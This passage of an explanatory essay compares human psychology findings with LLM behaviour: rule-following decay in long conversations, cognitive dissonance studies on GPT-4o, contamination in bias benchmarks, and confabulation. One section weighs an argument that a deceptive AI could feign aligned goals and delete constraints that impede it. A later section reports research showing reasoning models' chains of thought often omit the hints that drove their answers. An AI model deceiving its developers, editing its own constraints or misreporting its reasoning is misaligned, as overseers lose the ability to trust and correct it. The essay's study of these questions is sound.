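Starting a new conversation removes the problem, provided that nobody pastes the old one into it. The model starts again with the rules at the top and nothing to dilute them, which no person can do. Gamage recommends the less drastic step of repeating the rules every few turns and says that this restores compliance, but doesn't report an experiment on it. Repeating the rules should help under either explanation, though the model might still copy some bullet points from earlier in the conversation.

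A model could also show a decline without having done any work. A network's output depends on its input text, regardless of who wrote it, so a model that receives a long transcript from another model should show whatever decline the transcript causes. Gamage's data include a similar case. When the input also contained about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools, Qwen obeyed the ban on bullet points in only 10 percent of its reports at turn 5, a level that it otherwise reached at turn 25. Reading these descriptions is not effort in any sense relevant to a theory of willpower. Length does not fully explain the effect, since in two other models neutral filler of similar length did much less harm than the tool descriptions, or none.

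The motivational accounts don't transfer much better. An LLM writing a report isn't giving up another activity, such as checking a phone. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to cut its work short if scoring penalised long answers, and a model could also have learned from human text to write like a tired person. Both would be learned behaviour, and researchers could look for it by keeping the input's length fixed and changing only its description of the work so far.

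The choice of word therefore affects what people do about the problem. Someone who thinks of an agent as tired might schedule breaks or give it easier tasks in the afternoon, while someone who thinks its input is crowded will shorten the conversation, repeat the rules, and use a separate program to check the important ones.

### Burnout as a brake on deception

Arguments about AI alignment very rarely rest on depletion. An essay on an online forum comes close, and its author believed that nobody in psychology or AI safety had made the connection before. Most people who apply psychology to AI argue that AI will resemble humans, but this author argues that a human weakness keeps people safe and that AI won't have it.

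The essay starts from a common fear in alignment research, that an AI might pretend to share its developers' goals while it pursues others. People could do this too, so the author asks why more of them don't become tireless, highly capable deceivers. The author proposes that human needs for rest, connection and honest expression are part of the body, and that the planning mind can suppress them but can't rewrite them. Suppressing them takes energy, so anyone who keeps up a pretense for long enough becomes stressed, burns out, and loses the ability to carry out complicated plans. An AI whose principles are only software could delete the ones that got in its way, feel no conflict, and carry on. The author concludes that engineers should put an AI's basic constraints where its planning can't alter them. The argument applies to future systems that can modify their own goals and explicitly excludes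 current language models.

The human evidence falls far short of supporting the first half of the argument. In the best result available, people who spent half an hour looking away from flashes did somewhat worse at the next task. The essay's argument depends on an effect that builds up over months or years, comes from deception in particular, and eventually disables the deceiver. Even Baumeister's side lists chronic depletion in burnout among its new questions. And if incentives restore a depleted person's performance, as Baumeister reports, a deceiver with enough to gain could keep going. The literal claim about energy has the weakest support, because it depends on something like the glucose theory.

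There are also counterexamples. Kim Philby spied for the Soviet Union for decades, many of them inside British intelligence, and Bernard Madoff's fraud lasted at least as long as many people's careers. The essay allows for psychopaths by suggesting that suppression takes them less effort, or that they stick to simpler schemes, but a limit on deception that fails for the most dangerous people offers little protection. Burnout is also common among nurses and teachers who aren't deceiving anyone. Most people probably stay fairly honest because they care about one another and expect to get caught if they lie.

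The second half of the argument is stronger without the first. We know from how LLMs compute, not from research on burnout, that keeping up a pretence doesn't deplete anything in them. A deceptive model might still slip up in a long conversation. Keeping a secret means following a prohibition, and if models follow prohibitions less reliably as the text gets longer, a model might reveal at turn 25 something it had concealed at turn 5. This is speculation from an experiment on bullet points, and a capable agent could avoid the problem by keeping notes, so it would be unwise to count on such slips.

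The recommendation to prevent a system from editing the rules that constrain it also holds without any evidence about human burnout. If the system can edit those rules, they constrain it only until it changes them.

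## Whether models share a human bias or recall the experiment

A language model can write like a tired person without having depleted any mental resource, because its training text includes writing by tired people. That text also includes psychology textbooks that describe famous experiments on human bias and report their results, so a model tested with one of these experiments may already have learned how participants are expected to respond. This is a form of contamination, which means that a test, or a description of its expected result, appears in a model's training data. A model that gives the expected answer may have the bias, may be reproducing the published result, or may be responding to an unrelated detail of the prompt.

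Cognitive dissonance is a useful case because the evidence now conflicts with the textbook account. For decades psychologists reported that people who argue against their own views change their minds more if they chose to do it than if someone told them to. A very large replication found no such difference in people. A year later, another team found the difference in GPT-4o.

### Arguing for higher fees

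Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people find it unpleasant to hold inconsistent beliefs and try to reduce the discomfort. In a 1959 experiment, he and James Carlsmith gave students a deliberately boring task, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it had been fun. The students who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. According to the theory, $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 wasn't, so the students who got $1 reduced their discomfort by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad.

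Psychologists call this procedure induced compliance. Later versions mostly had participants write an essay instead of telling a lie, and varied how much choice they had instead of how much they were paid. For example, the experimenter either tells students who oppose higher tuition fees to write arguments in favour of them, or asks them to and reminds them that taking part is voluntary. Students who agreed freely should feel more dissonance and move further towards the essay's position because, unlike those who had no choice, they can't blame the experimenter.

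Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their study on a 1983 experiment with 10 people in each condition and a reported effect size of 2.40, three times the threshold psychologists use for a large effect. They added a group that freely wrote about other policies the university might look into. Most students had rated their agreement with a fee increase from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree) at least a week before the experiment, and they rated it again after writing.

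| Essay | Rating before | Rating after | Average change | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For higher fees, by choice | 1.60 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 6.50 | 2.61 |
| For higher fees, by instruction | 1.66 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 4.44 | 2.66 |
| Other policies, by choice | 1.62 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 6.91 | 1.89 |

(The changes cover only students who gave both ratings, so they don't exactly match the differences between the columns.)

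Choice made no detectable difference. The effect size for the ratings after writing was −0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04, which is consistent with only a tiny effect in the predicted direction. But students who argued for higher fees ended up more favourable to them than students who wrote about something else, with an effect size of 0.26.

The effect of the topic fits Festinger's original theory, which was about inconsistency more than choice. But self-persuasion could also explain it, since anyone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for a fee increase may find some of them persuasive. The students who wrote about other policies didn't think of such reasons, so the comparison can't separate dissonance from self-persuasion. Vaidis and colleagues point out that students felt more conflicted when they argued for higher fees, as dissonance theory predicts.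 Yet among those who did so by choice, the most conflicted students ended up *less* favourable to the increase. This is a problem for the idea that discomfort drives people to change their minds, though the students who hated the increase most may have felt worst and changed their minds least.

### Whether the students felt free

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who study dissonance, objected that the choice manipulation was too weak. The students who were told to write their essays rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44, close to the middle of the scale, so they may have felt responsible for their essays too, and both groups would then have felt dissonance.

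Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They agreed that the rating was higher than in most earlier studies, but found nine that had reported even higher ratings and still counted as support for the theory. The objection also assumes that dissonance is fully triggered once perceived choice passes some level below 4.44, and dissonance researchers have never agreed on whether such a threshold exists. If dissonance instead grows steadily with perceived choice, the two-point gap between the groups' ratings should have produced some difference in attitudes.

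Pauer and colleagues (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how free the students said they had felt, regardless of what the experimenter had told them. Among those who argued for higher fees, only the ones who said they had felt very free shifted their attitudes towards the essay's position. This is the best evidence for dissonance theory, but students weren't randomly assigned to feel free. As Sleegers and colleagues note, a student who strongly opposed the increase may have felt less free to write the essay and also been harder to persuade. Among the students who wrote about other policies, those who felt freer changed their attitudes less, and it isn't clear how dissonance theory would explain that.

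Other objections concerned face masks, the length of the essays and a short filler task at the start. The replication team replied convincingly to the last of these that if a few minutes on another task can prevent dissonance, then dissonance must be very rare in ordinary life, where people are nearly always occupied with other things.

The older evidence for the effect is weak. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 earlier studies that used the essay task and manipulated choice. The median study had 13.5 people per condition, and none was preregistered. If the true effect were 0.43, a typical published effect in social psychology, an experiment of that size would detect it less than one time in five. A long run of successes at those odds implies that many failures went unpublished.

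The claim that free choice increases attitude change in this procedure now has little support. The replication team doesn't claim to have refuted dissonance theory, since it tested only one of several procedures.

### GPT-4o on Vladimir Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, including Eddie Harmon-Jones, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025). In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution, each in a separate conversation. The researchers then announced an unrelated task, told the model to disregard the essay and rely on its broad knowledge, and asked it to answer four questions about Putin's leadership on a 7-point scale. GPT-4o still rated Putin much higher after a favourable essay and much lower after a hostile one.

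The second study had 900 conversations and varied the choice. In half of them, the researchers simply demanded an essay of a certain kind. In the other half, they told GPT-4o that it could choose freely, but that they already had plenty of one kind and the other would be more useful. Lehr and colleagues predicted in advance that this would make no difference, because a machine presumably has no sense of itself as an agent. It did make one. These are the average ratings, in standard deviations from the overall mean:

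| Essay | Ordered | "Free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The effect size for choice was 0.98 after favourable essays and 0.25 after hostile ones, but the offer of a choice also raised the ratings slightly after essays unrelated to Putin. Measured against the matching control essays, choice added 0.29 to the shift in favour of Putin and 0.27 to the shift against him. Lehr and colleagues also had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays' quality, and found that better essays did not explain the difference.

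About three quarters of GPT-4o's shift occurred even when it had no choice, so choice had a smaller effect than the headline suggests. Lehr and colleagues considered this part of the shift unlike human behaviour, because people supposedly change little when they have no choice, and suggested that favourable text simply leads to more favourable text. They considered the extra shift under choice humanlike. The 39 laboratories found the reverse in people, who changed their minds as much under instruction as when given a choice.

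Lehr and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's effects were far larger than those in human research, and Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) asked whether AI might be even more irrational than people. Effect sizes can't support that comparison, because they are calculated by dividing the change in rating by the spread of individual scores. People bring different opinions to an experiment, while 150 conversations with one model under the same instructions differ only because the program picks tokens partly at random. The model's scores therefore vary much less, so a modest change in rating can produce a very large effect size.

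### Essays by someone else

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argued that writing the essay played no part in the change in the model's ratings. They repeated the first study three times with the original prompts, but in some conversations the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings moved towards the essay's position whoever had written it. This happened even when the researchers put the whole exchange into one message and only labelled the essay as the model's or the user's.

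People can be persuaded by reading an essay as well as by writing one, so this doesn't make the model unlike a person. But it undermines the dissonance explanation for the shift in the first study, because reading someone else's essay doesn't involve acting against your own beliefs.

Cummins and colleagues are less convincing about choice, which they didn't vary. They argue that everything an LLM does depends on its input text, so an effect of "free choice" is just another effect of input text, like the odd changes that follow from reformatting a prompt. The premise is true, but the same argument could be made against any finding about any LLM. A better reason for doubt is that the two prompts differed in more than choice, since only the "free choice" prompt explained what the researchers needed and why.

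In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) stand by their description of GPT-4o as mimicking humanlike dissonance and deny having attributed sentience to it. They also present new data that they say invalidate the evidence in the critics' letter. Settling the question would require an experiment that varies both whether a choice is offered and who writes the essay. If offering a choice increases the shift only when the model writes the essay, the model's own act matters. If it increases the shift equally when the user pastes in an essay, the words about choice are enough to produce the effect.

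### An effect that people didn't show

GPT-4o therefore behaved as people do in the literature, but not as several thousand people did in the replication. It may have learned the behaviour from the literature. Its training text almost certainly included many accounts of dissonance experiments in which choice mattered, most of them older than the replication. By the human-text argument, a model should resemble people as they are described in writing, and in this case the descriptions appear to have been wrong.

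GPT-4o may instead be inferring what the essay's writer believes, which wouldn't require psychology textbooks in its training data. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris had people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guess what the writers really thought. Readers assumed that the writers largely believed what they had written, even when they knew the writers had been told which side to take, but they assumed it more strongly when the writers had chosen. GPT-4o's ratings follow the same pattern. To predict text, a network has to work out what the author would say next, and an author who volunteered to praise Putin probably likes him more than one who wrote under orders. On this account, GPT-4o resembles a reader of the essay rather than a writer who has to reconcile it with their own views, which would also explain why the shift occurred when the user supplied the essay. This explanation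 doesn't assume that GPT-4o feels discomfort or has a self, but nobody has tested it directly.

Lehr and colleagues also inferred from the choice effect that a model that responds to choice must have at least a functional counterpart of a self. They reasoned that choice matters in people because people have a self to keep consistent. But in the replication, choice didn't affect the students, who presumably had selves. Showing the effect in this procedure is therefore not evidence that a model has a self. The study did still find that GPT-4o's stated opinions follow the text in its input, despite instructions to ignore it. This matters to anyone who asks a model for a balanced assessment after having it write something one-sided.

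Even that observation may not hold for every way of setting up a model. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used Concordia, software for simulating people with LLMs, to build agents that follow three theories of attitude change and run them through three classic experiments, including Festinger and Carlsmith's boring task. A minimal agent with none of the theories built in showed no attitude change in any condition. The contrast with GPT-4o is a reason not to assume that all LLMs respond the same way after acting against their opinions.

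### Naming the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) introduces PsyAgentBench, a benchmark for testing when models show famous biases. Each experiment has a "named" version, in which the prompt identifies the psychological effect being studied, and a "blind" version, which presents the same task as routine work. Each of these has a textbook form and an invented form, which makes four conditions. The invented form keeps the structure of the task but replaces the content, so that the model is less likely to have seen anything like it. Bose also ran every condition with and without a sentence that described the model as agreeable or disagreeable.

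If the bias is a general tendency of the model, it should appear in the blind conditions. If the model is instead recalling a particular textbook result, the effect should shrink when the content is new.

The conformity task comes from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after several confederates of the experimenter had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the group about a third of the time. In Bose's version, five scripted agents give the wrong answer before the model replies, and the invented task uses strings of symbols instead of lines. The other three tasks ran only on gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. Its results without a personality sentence, with all measures running from 0 for no effect to 1 for the largest possible effect or, for anchoring, an answer that copies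 the anchor, were:

| Effect | People | Blind, textbook | Named, textbook | Blind, invented | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | about 0.37 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Anchoring | about 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing | about 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost | about 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the textbook version of the conformity task, gpt-oss-120B went along with the group 83.3 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned the Asch experiment and never when it didn't. It often wrote the correct answer first, then wrote that it would follow the consensus. That looks more like role-play than misjudging the lines. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed with either prompt.

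Researchers who study people take great care to avoid using participants who recognise the experiment. Vaidis and colleagues excluded 411 students who had worked out what the study was about. A prompt that mentions a *conformity* experiment reveals what is being studied and also comes close to asking for conformity. Bose accepts that the results can't distinguish a model that recognises the experiment from one that follows a hint. Giving the experiment the wrong name would help, because if a model was told it was in an anchoring study and still followed the group, the name would not have caused it to conform.

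The personality sentences have the same weakness. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as someone who "values group harmony highly", the larger Llama model conformed in 46.2 percent of trials on the textbook task but only 3.8 percent on the invented one. This drop suggests that the model had learned something about Asch's line task in particular. Under the same instructions, gpt-oss-120B fell only from 96.7 to 85.8 percent, which Bose reads as a more general tendency. Without the sentence about harmony, however, it lost more than half of the effect, so the generality may have come largely from that instruction.

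Models can still be swayed by their peers. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), agents changed their answers on green energy when enough others disagreed. The threshold was above 70 percent disagreement for Gemini 1.5 Flash and between 40 and 50 percent for a small version of GPT-4o. A model can sensibly ignore the group when judging the length of a line, which has an obvious right answer, and still listen to it on a policy question, where the opinions of others are at least some evidence. The zeros in Bose's blind conditions are therefore weak evidence of how agents will behave when they debate a difficult question.

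### Anchors, frames and money already spent

Anchoring is the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for people who saw 65. The anchoring index divides the difference between the answers by the difference between the anchors, here 20/55, or about 0.36.

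Most people know a little about such questions, and their answers end up somewhere between the anchor and what they would have said without it. gpt-oss-120B instead gave the answer it had learned on general-knowledge questions, where the anchor had no effect, and practically repeated the anchor on questions about invented commodities. Bose points out that repeating the anchor may not be a bias, because the number in the prompt is the only clue about a commodity nobody has heard of. An experimenter could check by telling the model that the number came from spinning a wheel. If the model still repeated the number, it would be making the same mistake people make.

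Framing is a change in preference when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 600 people are at risk. Most participants prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 of them to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same programme is described as one in which 400 people will certainly die, most prefer the gamble. When the prompt named the study, gpt-oss-120B took the sure option in 99.4 percent of trials if the prompt described lives saved and 37.5 percent if it described deaths. When the prompt did not name the study, the model nearly always took the sure option with either description.

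The effect was even larger on an invented story about failed deliveries, which rules out simple recall of the published percentages. The model could still have learned how framing experiments are supposed to turn out and applied the pattern to new material. Changing the story can't detect this more abstract kind of contamination. The comparison also used only one story of each kind, so the particular story might explain the increase. When the prompt named the study and described the model as sceptical and independent-minded, the effect reversed.

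The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue with a failing project because of the money already spent on it. Nothing Bose tried produced it. The prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective, which may have made the question too easy. But another study Bose cites found weak or negligible sunk cost effects in eight models, so the result isn't peculiar to this design.

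All three of these biases have been replicated in people. The Many Labs project, published in 2014, retested 13 classic effects with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples. It found anchoring effects above d = 1 on all four anchoring questions, larger than first reported. The framing effect was about 0.6, roughly half its original size, and the sunk cost effect was about 0.3. Asch's line experiment has also been replicated. In a 2023 study by Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader, Swiss students followed the group's wrong answers about a third of the time.

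Strong evidence for an effect in people did little to predict whether these models would show it. The sunk cost effect is real in people but absent in gpt-oss-120B, while GPT-4o shows the choice effect in dissonance even though the best human data do not. In the earlier formula, a high probability that the human finding is real (h) did not imply a high probability that it carries over (t).

### Agreeing with the published record

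Single experiments like these could be unrepresentative, so it helps to look at many at once. In 2025 Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou published a study that ran 156 psychology and management experiments on three LLMs. The models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects and 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, usually with larger effects than in people.

For main effects, that is well above the rate of about half that Tyner and colleagues found with new human participants. The two projects sampled different studies, so the exact size of the gap doesn't mean much. Still, a model that matches published results more often than new participants do may be recalling those results.

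When the original experiments had found no effect, the models still produced a significant result 68 to 83 percent of the time. Some of those experiments may have been too small to detect a real effect, and a model's answers vary so little that even a trivial difference can reach significance. But the models showed effects about as often when people had shown none as when they had, so a significant result from a model is almost no evidence about whether the effect exists in people. The direction of the effect may be informative, because the models would have reproduced far fewer of the main effects if the directions of their effects had been random.

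In a 2025 experiment, Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of short moral scenarios while keeping nearly all the words, unlike Bose's invented tasks, which reword a problem but keep its structure. People and models had previously rated the original scenarios in much the same way. In one, someone cuts off a village elder's beard to shame him, and changing "shame" to "shave" turns the insult into a service. People's ratings changed a great deal after such edits, while the models' ratings stayed closer to what they had been. This was true even of Centaur, a model trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. The agreement on the original scenarios had therefore overstated how well the models tracked human moral judgment.

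### Telling the explanations apart

Each of these experiments rules out some explanations and leaves others open. A researcher who wants to know why a model shows a human bias can combine several controls:

| Control | How to read the result |
|---|---|
| Leave out the experiment's name | An effect that disappears depended on the label |
| Give the wrong name | A model that shows the named effect is following the label |
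| Keep the structure and invent the content | An effect that disappears probably came from memory of the original |
| Keep the wording and change the meaning | An answer that stays the same depends on the wording |
| Have the user supply the essay | A shift that remains doesn't depend on the model's own act |
| Say that the anchor is random | A model that still follows it isn't treating it as a clue |
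| Paraphrase every condition many times | An effect that comes and goes depends on incidental wording |

Researchers also need to count refusals. Bose ran a fifth experiment, in which the model divided points between members of two arbitrary groups, to see whether it would favour its own group. On the textbook version, with the study named and no personality sentence, gpt-oss-120B refused 23.8 percent of the time. With either personality sentence, it refused no more than 2.5 percent of the time. Any comparison of favouritism between those conditions would mix up a change in bias with a change in which answers were available. Bose nearly missed the refusals because the software didn't recognise their curly apostrophes and filed them as formatting errors.

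Psychology's failed replications make a further control possible. For most well-known biases, people behave as the textbooks describe, so a model that shows the bias could have learned it from the textbooks or from how people behave. Where a large replication has contradicted the textbooks, the two sources predict different behaviour. Researchers could test a model on equally famous effects, half of which held up in large replications and half of which, like much of social priming, didn't. A model that showed both halves equally would be following the literature, while one that showed only the effects that held up would have picked up something about people that the textbooks got wrong. Newer models are also trained on reports of the failures, so the best effects to test are those whose failure became public only after a model's training data ended. GPT-4o's response to choice is one result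 of this kind, and it matched the textbooks.

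## Whether models explain themselves as people do

Researchers often say that a language model confabulates when it gives a false account of how it reached an answer. *Latent Introspection* (2026), for example, uses the word for a 2023 experiment in which misleading cues changed models' answers and the models gave other reasons for those answers. The word suggests a comparison with shoppers who misjudged why they preferred a stocking, people who defended choices they hadn't made, and patients who made up reasons for actions controlled by one half of their brain. Critics dispute what each of these findings means. But the evidence that models misreport their reasons comes from experiments on models, and most of it would hold even if all the human findings were overturned.

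### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments, and that they explain a judgment by applying a theory about what usually causes judgments of that kind. On this account, the explanation is correct only if the theory happens to fit.

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this raised the rate of expected answers (here, Tide) from 10 to 20 percent. The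 students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs and gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide". Such reasons could have been true for about half of those who gave the expected answer after memorising the related pairs, since 10 percent gave it without any cue.

The best evidence for the theory comes from a study of 152 students who read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some read a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same pattern of effects. They can't have been observing their own reactions to the description, so the students who had read it may not have been either.

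Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in general. They found the position effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes. They also relied heavily on dissonance research. In one such experiment, students who had changed their minds after writing an essay believed they had always held their new opinion. That result depends on the students' attitudes shifting, but not on free choice causing the shift, so the failure to replicate the choice effect barely weakens it. Few studies directly followed up the 1977 work. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the 1977 article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but knew of no experimental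 programme that continued it.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested whether people knew what caused their decision, which is different from knowing how they made it. A shopper might correctly report comparing the feel of the stockings and still not know why the last pair felt best.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people know how they make choices. People made 100 choices between two homes, each described by nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. In two studies, the reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44. In a third study, which used films instead of homes,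 the correlation was 0.57.

People could have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose. To check this, Morris and colleagues showed the choices to other people and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. These observers' average correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so people apparently know something about their own choices that an observer can't infer. But the task made accurate reports easier. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report (without them, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82). The researchers also listed every attribute and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. So people may be good at reporting how they weighed the reasons in front of them and still miss an influence like the position of a stocking.

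### Choices people didn't make

Nisbett and Wilson could usually show only that a group had misjudged an influence, not which person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues solved this problem with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed the person the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

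People noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 trials (13 percent), and in no more than 26 percent when the researchers also counted what they said later. They explained the switched choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones. Some cited a feature that only the face they had not chosen had, such as dark hair after choosing a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had chosen, so the explanations sometimes still reflected the original decision.

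Other researchers have replicated this effect, called choice blindness, many times. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications with consumer products and moral decisions, and *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports an immediate detection rate of 16.9 percent in Singapore. The dispute is about whether people who say nothing have failed to notice the manipulation.

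Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that many people notice when their choice is switched. Forty-one people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which later showed each of them the wrong photograph eight times. They objected in 56 percent of those trials. Afterwards they picked out 115 of the 138 switches they had let pass, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened in the trials they let pass, as pupils do when people are surprised. Ten people never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the switches were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them anyway. Someone who knowingly makes up a reason to be cooperative isn't confabulating, because people who confabulate believe the reasons they give.

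Grassi and colleagues have a strong case for photographs but a weaker one for faces. When 23 people judged faces, as in the original experiment, they later identified only 20 of the 68 switches they hadn't reported. Neither experiment used a card trick, and a card trick gives people more reason to doubt their memory than a computer error does. Some of the original participants probably noticed and kept quiet, while others didn't notice, and nobody knows how many were in each group.

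### The chicken shed

The clearest human case of a separate explaining process comes from patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. In most people, only the left hemisphere can speak, and it receives the right half of the visual field. In Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes showing a bird's foot to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to the right. Each hand then pointed to a matching card. The right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken, and the left hand chose a shovel. When asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel, the patient said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

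The speaking hemisphere hadn't seen the snow, so it made up a reason from what it had seen. Gazzaniga calls the process that makes up such reasons "the interpreter". *A little history goes a long way* describes another case, in which an experimenter flashed the command "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient stood up and explained, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

Researchers dispute how completely the operation cuts off the speaking hemisphere. According to *Split brain* (2017), the textbook claim that patients can respond to things on their left only with the left hand is not always true. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) is a review by researchers from both sides of the dispute. They agree that patients can report, in words or with either hand, that something appeared and where. Most patients still can't compare the shapes of two objects when one is on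 each side. The reviewers disagree about how the remaining information crosses. It could travel through deeper connections that the surgeons left alone, or one hemisphere could pick up on tiny movements that the other causes. They also agree that the evidence can't settle whether these patients have one consciousness or two.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) has since confirmed the basic effect in new patients. Three people with a complete cut showed the expected failures to pass information between hemispheres. A fourth, with about a centimetre of the fibres left, performed as if the whole bundle were intact. The researchers did not ask patients to explain their actions, so the evidence for the interpreter still comes mostly from a few earlier patients.

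Most of this dispute doesn't affect the chicken-shed story, which requires only that the speaking hemisphere didn't know about the snow. It could still have known that something had appeared on the left. Generalising from these patients to everyone else is a larger step. In his article, Gazzaniga warns against generalising too quickly even from one patient to another, because the right hemispheres of the first three patients turned out to be unusually good at language.

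### Hints that models leave out

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an experiment on models that resembles the stocking study. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always "(A)". This made GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 more likely to choose "(A)" on a new question, and the reasoning they wrote to support it almost never mentioned the pattern. Cues like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the result as models rationalizing answers taken from superficial cues. Both models are long out of date, but researchers still use the method.

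*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, tested whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that influence their answers. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged using it. After correcting for switches that would have happened by chance, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief.

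Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. The measured rate of faithfulness depends heavily on the test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described a cue's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A helpful hint points to the answer that good reasoning would reach anyway, so not mentioning it may be less misleading.

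Planted hints are artificial, and a model might be faithful when nobody is trying to mislead it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested this with ordinary questions. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives contradictory answers to two questions and argues differently each time. For example, it might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped. Reasoning models did better than others, but they weren't entirely faithful either.

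### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

The closest match to Nisbett and Wilson's theory comes from arithmetic. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One pathway estimated that the sum was about 92. Another determined that the sum must end in 5, because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

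The model learned its method of adding because that method helped it predict text. It learned to describe addition from text in which people explain arithmetic, and nothing in that training forced the description to match the method. Similarly, the students who read Updike seem to have explained their reactions with common beliefs about what moves readers. We know about the model's mistake only because researchers compared its explanation with its internal activity. Their tracing method is limited, because it uses a simplified copy of the network that captures only part of the computation.

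The explanation in this result also came after the answer. If the model had written out the carrying first, it might have used that method, because each written step would have been available to the next.

### Changing the reasoning to see if the answer changes

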